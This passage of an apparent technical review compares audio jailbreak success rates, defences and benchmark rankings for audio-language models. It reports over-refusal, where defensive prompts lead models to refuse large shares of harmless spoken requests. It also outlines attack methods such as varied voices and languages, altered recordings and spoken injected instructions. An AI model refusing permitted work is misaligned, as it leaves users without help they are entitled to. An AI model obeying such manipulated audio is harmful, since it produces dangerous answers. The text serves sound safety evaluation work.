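The per-try rate estimates how often a single request succeeds. The rate that counts a request as successful if any try works estimates how often a persistent attacker succeeds and, like worst-case accuracy, depends on how many tries the test allows. JALMBench counts some attacks as successful if any of 40 or even 600 versions works, so those results aren't comparable with its 21.5% success rate for plain spoken requests.

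Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, measured cost as well as success. They gave ten open models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from the text set JailbreakBench, all in synthetic speech, and timed the preparation of the recordings, the models' replies and the judging. Dividing the time per request by the success rate gives a rough cost per success:

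| Test | Attack success rate | Seconds per request | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request, one try | 7.1% | 3.3 | 47 |
| Most effective rewording, one try | 37.6% | 11.9 | 32 |
| Altered copies of the recording, any of 20 | 22.3% | 58.5 | 262 |
| Different spoken deliveries, any of 20 | 45.8% | 74.8 | 163 |

Varying the delivery gave the highest success rate, but each success took 74.8 seconds, about five times as long as with the best rewording. A ranking by success rate alone would not show this difference. The times depend on the hardware, and more than half of the 74.8 seconds went on making the recordings, so an attacker who already had them would need much less time.

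The tries were far from independent. If each of 20 tries had its own 7.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(1-0.071)^{20}\approx77\%$$

The measured rates were 45.8% and 22.3%. Some requests probably failed on nearly every try while others succeeded repeatedly, so a tester can't work out the result of 20 tries from the result of one.

The 45.8% also can't be attributed to tone of voice alone. The 20 deliveries varied in language as well as accent, emotion, age, gender and speed, and only 283 of the 2,000 recordings were in English. Translation changes the words as well as the sound. The 22.3% for altered copies is a better estimate of the effect of sound, because those recordings kept the same English speech.

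### Defences and over-refusal

The cost study also tested two defences: VoiceShield, a separate model that screens incoming speech, and a system prompt that told the model to be careful.

| | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, plain request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Attack success, average of five attacks | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Attack success, any of 20 deliveries | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
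| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield barely affected the attack that varied the delivery. The prompt worked much better, but the models refused almost half of the harmless requests when it was used. For plain requests, the prompt prevented about seven harmful answers per 100 harmful requests and added 29 refusals per 100 harmless ones. Few companies would accept that trade, since most voice assistant users ask harmless questions. A test with only harmful requests would have made the prompt look almost completely successful.

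Peng and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Their best defensive prompt lowered the average attack success rate by 19.6 points but made the models less useful. Filtering the replies lowered the rate by 18.0 points. In their survey, Luo and colleagues conclude that research on attacks is well ahead of research on defences.

### Testing a separate safety filter

A safety filter labels recordings rather than answering them, so a developer can test it on its own. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) introduces a filter of the same name and a benchmark for it, AudioSafetyBench. One part of the filter detects dangerous sounds, such as gunfire, and the voices of children or public figures. The other transcribes the speech and classifies the words. Rules combine the results, so the filter can block a false announcement in a politician's voice but allow the same voice to discuss the weather.

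Of AudioSafetyBench's 13,535 English items, 4,275 have unsafe content and another 4,275 are harmless items, such as news reports and safety training, that resemble unsafe ones. Translations of 1,350 items extend the benchmark to 17 languages. Three people reviewed the items, and the team kept only those on which all three agreed.

Averaged over AudioSafetyBench's three sets and four outside benchmarks, AudioGuard was right 87.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for Gemini 3 and 67.2% for GPT-Audio. A prediction counted as correct only if the system got both the sound and the content right, where both applied. On AudioSafetyBench's speech set, the gap was much larger:

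| System | Content correct | Voice correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 93.6% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 93.4% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-Audio | 84.6% | 28.9% | 28.9% |

Gemini 3 was as good as AudioGuard at deciding whether the words were safe, but its joint score was low because it did worse on the voices. The task included naming public figures, and AudioGuard had trained on more than 6,000 such identities, while the general models had only a prompt. Exact string matching may also have marked some correct answers as wrong because they were worded differently. If a product doesn't need to recognise speakers, the relevant scores are in the content column.

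Two of the published accuracy figures for AudioGuard are inconsistent. On recordings from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find failures) with the voice generator ElevenLabs, its joint accuracy is 89.0% but its sound accuracy is 79.0%. A joint score can't exceed the score for either part on the same recordings. AudioGuard was also reported as faster, taking 1.4 seconds to Gemini 3's 3.2, but it ran on a local machine, while Gemini's time included sending the audio over the internet. The gap therefore includes network delay as well as any difference in processing speed.

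Accuracy on a balanced test is also a poor guide to what share of alarms will be false in use. Suppose the content filter is right 93.6% of the time on both safe and unsafe speech, and 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. It would catch about 94 harmful requests and wrongly flag about 634 harmless ones, so 87% of its alarms would be false. The real share might be lower, because the harmless test items are deliberately difficult. Publishing the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately would let developers do this calculation for their own users.

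The filter's thresholds control this balance. Average accuracy on AudioSafetyBench was 86.6% with both thresholds set to 0.5, 82.3% at 0.3, 80.9% at 0.7, and around 40% or less at 0.1 and 0.9. The content filter's F1 score was 0.86 in English and between 0.56 and 0.69 in the other 16 languages, although it did better in all of them than the model it was built from.

Background noise lowered AudioGuard's joint accuracy on speech from 83.2% to 79.3%. Gemini 3's accuracy fell only from 35.7% to 35.5%, but it had fewer correct answers to lose. Kang and colleagues don't state the signal-to-noise ratio, so it is hard to judge how demanding the test was. A developer who plans to use such a filter should repeat the test at several noise levels, with the accents and recording conditions of the product's users.

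## Whether a high benchmark score predicts robustness or safety

A company choosing a LALM for its telephone helpline can rely on MMAU scores alone if the models that do best on clean recordings also handle noise best and refuse harmful requests most often. A tester can check this by ranking the same models by accuracy on clean audio, accuracy on manipulated audio and safety, then comparing the rankings.

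Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the comparison. For *n* models without ties it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

A correlation calculated from only a few models means little. Three models have only six possible orders, so two unrelated rankings will match perfectly one time in six. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 needs about 30 models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, shows that small samples can mislead. For one pair of benchmarks, about a quarter of the random sets of seven models gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

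The tester also has to choose whether to rank models by their score in noise or by how many points noise takes off their score. A strong model can lose more points than a weak one and still score higher in noise. *AgentPerturb* (2026), a robustness study of text-based agents, uses the loss as a percentage of the clean score, so that a weak model doesn't look robust just because it had few points to lose.

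### Three models on three benchmarks

Mousavi and colleagues developed AnchorPrompt, a defence against altered inputs, and measured how three models performed before they added it:

| Benchmark | Model | Clean | Noise | Gaps | Echo | Wrong answer in the text | Wrong answer spoken in the clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | Audio Flamingo 3 | 75.5% | 73.6% | 72.7% | 71.6% | 29.7% | not tested |
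| MMAU | Qwen3-Omni | 74.8% | 67.2% | 63.8% | 70.4% | 40.6% | not tested |
| MMAU | Qwen2.5-Omni | 73.4% | 67.8% | 65.6% | 68.1% | 31.1% | not tested |
| MMAR | Qwen3-Omni | 62.0% | 50.2% | 44.8% | 55.7% | 29.2% | not tested |
| MMAR | Audio Flamingo 3 | 57.8% | 53.8% | 50.6% | 52.0% | 13.0% | not tested |
| MMAR | Qwen2.5-Omni | 54.2% | 46.2% | 39.9% | 46.8% | 16.8% | not tested |
| SAKURA | Qwen3-Omni | 73.0% | 68.9% | 63.3% | 68.7% | 36.8% | 40.0% |
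| SAKURA | Audio Flamingo 3 | 68.2% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 56.9% | 8.2% | 21.8% |
| SAKURA | Qwen2.5-Omni | 65.9% | 58.8% | 58.8% | 57.4% | 27.4% | 29.5% |

The noise column averages results at 10 and 0 dB, and the gaps column averages results with 40% and 60% of the clip silenced. For the written test, the researchers added to the question a sentence asserting that a randomly chosen wrong option was correct.

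On MMAU, Audio Flamingo 3 has the best score both on clean audio and in noise, but the worst when the text asserts a wrong answer. The rank correlation with clean accuracy is 0.5 for noise and −0.5 for the written wrong answer. Three models are too few to prove much, and a written wrong answer isn't an acoustic change. The closest acoustic equivalent is a spoken wrong answer, which was tested only on SAKURA. There, the models ranked in the same order as they did with the written one.

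Qwen3-Omni leads every column on SAKURA, so the reversal at the top doesn't occur there. On MMAR, Audio Flamingo 3 moves from second place on clean recordings to first in noise. With the false written assertion, the models rank in the same order on all three benchmarks, with Qwen3-Omni first and Audio Flamingo 3 last, although the last two models are only nine questions apart on MMAU. A model's tendency to accept a false statement seems to have little to do with its rank on clean recordings.

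The clean ranking on MMAU is fragile. Audio Flamingo 3 leads Qwen3-Omni by about four questions out of 640. Qwen3-Omni declined to answer 46 of the clean questions (7.2%), which counted as wrong, while Audio Flamingo 3 declined none. If Qwen3-Omni had guessed on those 46, it would probably have got about 11 or 12 right and taken the lead.

Guessing may also help Audio Flamingo 3 in noise. At −20 dB, where the researchers think a model should decline to answer, it still answered every MMAU question, while Qwen2.5-Omni answered 59.4% and Qwen3-Omni 27.7%. Its high text-only baseline is also a reason to doubt its apparent robustness, but correcting for the text-only baselines that Foo and colleagues measured doesn't change the models' ranking in noise. Audio Flamingo 3 keeps about 87% of what the audio adds, Qwen2.5-Omni about 77% and Qwen3-Omni roughly 60%, although the two studies used different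 prompts.

Mousavi and colleagues also report clean-answer consistency, which is one minus the flip rate, and they count declining to answer as an answer. On MMAU, the models rank in the same order by consistency as by accuracy, both in noise (consistency of 87.4%, 84.2% and 81.6%) and with the written assertion (51.2%, 43.1% and 40.5%). A model can be consistently wrong, so consistency is useful only alongside accuracy.

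### Seventeen systems in AHELM

*AHELM* is a larger comparison of 14 LALMs from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba and three cascaded systems in which GPT-4o reads a transcript. It covers ten aspects: audio perception, knowledge, reasoning, emotion detection, bias, fairness, multilinguality, robustness, toxicity and safety. Most rankings use the mean win rate, which is the chance that a system beats another picked at random, averaged over the tests for each aspect.

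Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best overall win rate, 80.3%. *AHELM* credits it with first place in perception, reasoning, emotion detection, multilinguality and robustness, but the detailed results place it third in multilinguality and first in the other four. The best cascade, which combines GPT-4o mini Transcribe with GPT-4o, ranked sixth of the 17 systems overall, ahead of nine of the 14 LALMs.

The robustness ranking comes from Speech Robust Bench. Each system transcribes recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, with artificial or environmental noise at three levels. The score is the word error rate:

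$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and *N* is the number of words in the correct transcript. A lower value is better. The test therefore measures transcription in noise and involves no questions about the recording.

The safety ranking is based on the share of requests each system refused in one set of spoken jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety training. In the table, ranks are in brackets and an equals sign marks a tie.

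| System | Perception rank | Reasoning rank | Word error rate in noise | Jailbreak requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 3.9% (1) | 53.3% (7) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 2 | 12= | 10.3% (7) | 51.1% (8=) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 2= | 17.8% (9) | 30.6% (13) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental | 4 | 2= | 17.1% (8) | 31.1% (12) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 6 | 7.7% (6) | 28.9% (14) |
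| GPT-4o Audio, December 2024 | 6 | 11 | 45.1% (14) | 99.4% (1) |
| GPT-4o Audio, October 2024 | 7= | 14= | 82.2% (17) | 97.8% (4=) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, version 002 | 7= | 2= | 20.7% (10) | 26.1% (16) |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe + GPT-4o | 9 | 17 | 4.6% (2) | 98.9% (2=) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10 | 10 | 39.9% (13) | 46.7% (10) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 11 | 7 | 4.9% (4) | 25.0% (17) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, version 002 | 12= | 5 | 21.4% (12) | 26.7% (15) |
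| Whisper + GPT-4o | 12= | 12= | 5.3% (5) | 98.9% (2=) |
| GPT-4o Transcribe + GPT-4o | 14= | 16 | 4.7% (3) | 97.8% (4=) |
| GPT-4o mini Audio | 14= | 14= | 47.1% (15) | 96.7% (6) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, version 001 | 16 | 9 | 21.3% (11) | 51.1% (8=) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, version 001 | 17 | 8 | 49.8% (16) | 31.7% (11) |

These ranks give the following correlations, where a positive number means that systems with more of one quality tend to have more of the other:

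| Rankings compared | Systems | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and robustness | all 17 | 0.31 |
| Perception and robustness | 14 LALMs | 0.60 |
| Reasoning and robustness | all 17 | 0.09 |
| Perception and safety | all 17 | −0.08 |
| Reasoning and safety | all 17 | −0.71 |
| Reasoning and safety | 9 Gemini models | 0.05 |
| Robustness and safety | all 17 | 0.01 |

Including the cascades weakens the correlation between perception and robustness. They transcribe noisy speech very well, but the perception tests also cover coughs, laughter and everyday sounds, which a transcript mostly leaves out. Among the 14 LALMs alone, the correlation rises to 0.60. Some of that correlation comes from overlap between the tests, because one of the four perception tests is transcribing clean LibriSpeech recordings, the same task as the robustness test without the noise.

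Scores on the transcription tests with and without noise have a correlation of 0.77 across all 17 systems. However, five systems (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Qwen2.5-Omni and the Whisper cascade) have the same word error rate on both tests to three decimal places. This is implausible, because the same noise raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate from 4.3% to 17.8%. Someone may have copied the clean results into the noise table. Until that is resolved, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place for robustness is doubtful.

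Without those five systems, the correlation between clean and noisy error rates on the two transcription tests is still 0.89 among the other 12. Systems that made fewer errors on clean speech also tended to have fewer errors added by the noise (correlation 0.79). A capability score can therefore be quite informative about robustness when both tests use the same task and the manipulation is ordinary noise.

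The correlation of −0.71 between reasoning and safety mostly reflects which company made the models. The six systems that use OpenAI models refused 97–99% of the jailbreak requests, and the other 11 refused 25–53%. Among the nine Gemini models, the correlation disappears. Researchers first demonstrated this set of jailbreaks on GPT-4o, and *AHELM* suggests that OpenAI may have fixed that weakness.

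A general tendency to decline could also produce the negative correlation. One of the two reasoning tests includes questions that the recorded conversation doesn't answer, for which the correct response is "unanswerable". The OpenAI-based systems gave that response so often that it was correct only 12–17% of the time. Such a tendency would lower their reasoning scores and raise their refusal rates. *AHELM*'s safety test has no harmless requests, so it can't distinguish systems that refuse only harmful requests from those that also refuse harmless ones.

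### Nine models and spoken harmful requests

*SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) measured safety and several kinds of capability in nine models. For safety, the models received 100 harmful requests as synthetic speech in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, and in mixtures of two of those languages. GPT-4.1 sorted the replies into refusals, irrelevant replies and harmful answers. The capability tests covered solving spoken school mathematics problems, transcribing speech and identifying the topic of a spoken passage, in the same five languages.

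| Model | Spoken mathematics | Transcription (F1) | Topic of speech | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% | 97.8% | 76.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 91.8% | 87.3% | 66.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 74.1% | 96.8% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Voxtral Small | 72.9% | 63.2% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 43.0% | 95.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemma 4 | 14.8% | 95.3% | 68.3% | 29.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 6.3% | 80.3% | 65.3% | 25.4% |
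| SALMONN 13B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 54.1% | 17.7% |
| Gemma 3n | 2.1% | 94.0% | 66.5% | 8.2% |

Ceccatelli and colleagues conclude that strong comprehension doesn't ensure safety. One model, Voxtral, is enough to show this, because it ranked second in identifying topics and fourth in mathematics but gave harmful answers to almost half of the harmful requests.

It is less clear whether capable models tend to be safer, because the correlation depends on the capability. The rank correlation with safety is 0.63 for transcription, 0.28 for mathematics and 0.03 for topics. With nine models, none of these is significant at the usual 5% level. Removing one model, Gemma 3n, also raises the correlation between mathematics and safety from 0.28 to 0.64. Gemma 3n scored 2.1% in mathematics, mostly because it gave no answer to 91% of the problems.

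Audio Flamingo 3 tended to describe harmful recordings instead of responding to the requests in them. The researchers therefore had it transcribe each recording first and then reply to the transcript, so its attack success rate measures something closer to a cascade than to a direct response to audio.

Which model appears safer also depends on the safety test. In SpeechJBB, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 94.4% of requests and had the lowest attack success rate of the models tested, including GPT-4o. In *AHELM*, it refused 53.3%, and every OpenAI-based system did far better. The most likely reason is that *AHELM* used jailbreaks and SpeechJBB used plain requests, though the model versions may also differ. A company that wants to predict safety from a capability score therefore has to specify which kind of safety it means.

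### Why better understanding can help or hurt

The main argument that capability improves robustness is that a model that understands audio better can extract more information from a degraded recording. The transcription results in *AHELM* support this. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, larger models also gave more consistent answers when the speaker's accent, gender or language changed. Larger models often score higher on benchmarks, though size is only a rough proxy for accuracy.

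Evidence from text models is weaker. *AgentPerturb* compared ten models' positions on a general intelligence index with their relative losses on two benchmarks. More capable models tended to lose less, but neither correlation was significant when tested against 100,000 random reassignments of the scores. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others. However, the models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated, so even a direct robustness test may be a poor guide to robustness in a different setting.

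The opposing argument is that a model has to understand a voice before the voice can mislead it. Hou and colleagues compared the injection results of their five models with the models' scores on text tests of instruction following, reasoning and safety. Models that were better at following instructions tended to be less robust, most clearly when the added voice gave a competing instruction. Background sounds were an exception, perhaps because they contain no instructions. Models that reasoned better were also less robust in most of the tests. But models that did better on the safety test were more robust against every kind of added audio.

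This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The study fits trend lines through at most five points and gives no correlation coefficients. With five models, a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level only if the two rankings are identical or exactly reversed. Some of the negative trends may also come from the scoring, because a model that can't tell good recordings from bad ones gets a high judgement robustness score. Mousavi and colleagues' SAKURA results don't fit the simple version of the argument, since Qwen3-Omni had the highest clean accuracy and was also the most resistant to the spoken wrong answers.

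For harmful requests, both arguments fit into one equation. Let *u* be the share of requests that a model understands and *h* the share of those that it answers harmfully. If it never gives a harmful answer to a request it has misunderstood, then

$$\text{ASR}=u\times h$$

Suppose a new version of a model understands 90% of requests instead of 50%, so *u* rises by a factor of 1.8. If *h* stays at 40%, the attack success rate rises from 20% to 36%. If the developer also improves the safety training and *h* halves to 20%, the rate falls to 18%. Better understanding therefore makes a model more dangerous unless *h* falls by at least as large a factor as *u* rises. A capability benchmark gives some idea of *u* but doesn't measure *h*.

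SpeechJBB shows that *h* can change a great deal. Models understood less when requests mixed two languages other than English, answering 55.7% of harmless requests, compared with 70.9% when requests were in a single language. If *h* had stayed the same, the attack success rate should have fallen too, but it rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. The models' refusals seem to have weakened faster than their understanding. SALMONN was the clear exception, as its attack success rate fell from 24.8% to 10.7%. Mixing languages changes the words as well as the sound, so this isn't a pure test of acoustic manipulation.

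Adding audio to a text model can also raise *h*. Yang and colleagues report in their survey that LALMs are considerably less safe than the text models they are built on. A developer who adds a capability can therefore make the model less safe, and a capability ranking will reflect the new capability but not the loss of safety.

### Checking that a defence has not damaged the model

Capability benchmarks do have a use in safety work. A defence that makes a model refuse everything will pass any test made up only of attacks, so developers need to check that the model still does its ordinary job. Luo and colleagues checked this for their noise training and found that clean accuracy had risen by one point.

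AnchorPrompt is a useful example because Mousavi and colleagues published results with and without it for every model and benchmark. The method leaves the model unchanged and inserts eight trained vectors between the audio and the question. During training, one copy of the model answers the clean question, and a second copy, with the vectors, learns to give the same answer to an altered version. If the recording is silent or buried in noise at −20 dB, the second copy learns to reply "cannot determine". The training doesn't use the benchmark's correct answers as targets, so the defended model can learn to repeat the original model's mistakes.

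| Model and benchmark | Clean accuracy | Clean questions declined | Accuracy in noise | Accuracy with a wrong answer in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, SAKURA | 65.9% → 75.1% | 16.2% → 0.0% | 58.8% → 68.6% | 27.4% → 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAU | 73.4% → 73.3% | 3.0% → 0.0% | 67.8% → 67.2% | 31.1% → 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAR | 54.2% → 62.3% | 14.4% → 0.3% | 46.2% → 56.6% | 16.8% → 54.0% |
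| Qwen3-Omni, SAKURA | 73.0% → 79.3% | 10.3% → 0.0% | 68.9% → 78.1% | 36.8% → 80.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni, MMAU | 74.8% → 76.7% | 7.2% → 0.0% | 67.2% → 74.7% | 40.6% → 76.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni, MMAR | 62.0% → 69.5% | 13.0% → 0.0% | 50.2% → 66.1% | 29.2% → 66.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, SAKURA | 68.2% → 67.0% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 61.4% → 64.3% | 8.2% → 67.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | 75.5% → 74.4% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 73.6% → 71.4% | 29.7% → 72.2% |
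| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAR | 57.8% → 59.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 53.8% → 53.9% | 13.0% → 49.6% |

Clean accuracy rose in six of the nine cases and fell by at most 1.2 points in the others. On SAKURA clips containing a spoken wrong answer, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 68.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni, from 40.0% to 73.6% for Qwen3-Omni and from 21.8% to 52.1% for Audio Flamingo 3.

These results also bear on whether clean accuracy predicts robustness, and more directly than any comparison of different models, because Qwen2.5-Omni with AnchorPrompt differs from the original by only eight vectors. The model scores 73.3% on MMAU with AnchorPrompt and 73.4% without it, so a leaderboard would show almost no difference. When the text asserts a wrong answer, the model scores 66.9% with AnchorPrompt and 31.1% without it.

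The Qwen models gained clean accuracy partly because they stopped declining to answer questions. Qwen3-Omni had declined 7.2% of the MMAU questions. Guessing on those would have added about 1.8 points, nearly all of its 1.9-point gain. On SAKURA and MMAR, both Qwen models gained more than guessing would explain, so some of the answers they had withheld were probably right.

A small drop in clean accuracy doesn't establish that the damage is small. Audio Flamingo 3's fall of 1.1 points on MMAU is a net loss of seven questions out of 640. If the defence corrected *c* answers and spoiled *b*, the standard error of the difference is

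$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The paper doesn't give *b* and *c*. If they were 27 and 20, the 95% interval would run from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 1.0. A developer who had set the limit at a four-point loss beforehand could approve the defence, but one who had set it at two points would need to test more questions. Choosing the limit before seeing the result matters because "no significant drop" is easy to achieve with a small test.

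The check can also reveal a bad defence. Mousavi and colleagues instructed the model in writing to rely on the audible evidence and to decline to answer if there wasn't enough. With this instruction, Qwen2.5-Omni declined 33.4% of the clean MMAR questions, up from 14.4%, and its accuracy fell from 54.2% to 43.3%. It also became less accurate when the text gave a wrong answer.

Passing the check doesn't show whether a model can resist manipulations that the defence wasn't trained on. AnchorPrompt's training included noise, gaps and false statements, but no echo. With AnchorPrompt, Qwen2.5-Omni's loss from echo on MMAU rose from 5.3 to 5.9 points, and the share of answers that stayed the same fell from 82.8% to 78.6%. But Audio Flamingo 3's loss on SAKURA fell from 11.3 to 7.1 points.

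Multiple-choice questions may also miss the problem users would notice most, a model's failure to answer harmless requests. Ceccatelli and colleagues tested a defensive prompt that told models to restate an unclear request in English and confirm what the speaker meant before responding. Averaged over the nine models, the prompt reduced the share of harmful requests that got harmful answers from 18.4% to 12.5%, but it also reduced the share of harmless requests that the models answered from about 64% to 19%. Models may have responded to some of the other harmless requests by asking for confirmation, as the prompt encouraged. But GPT-4o refused 89.3% of the harmless requests with the prompt, compared with 10.8% without it. Multiple-choice questions about drum beats and animal calls could easily miss this, so tests of a voice assistant should include harmless spoken requests like those its users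 make.
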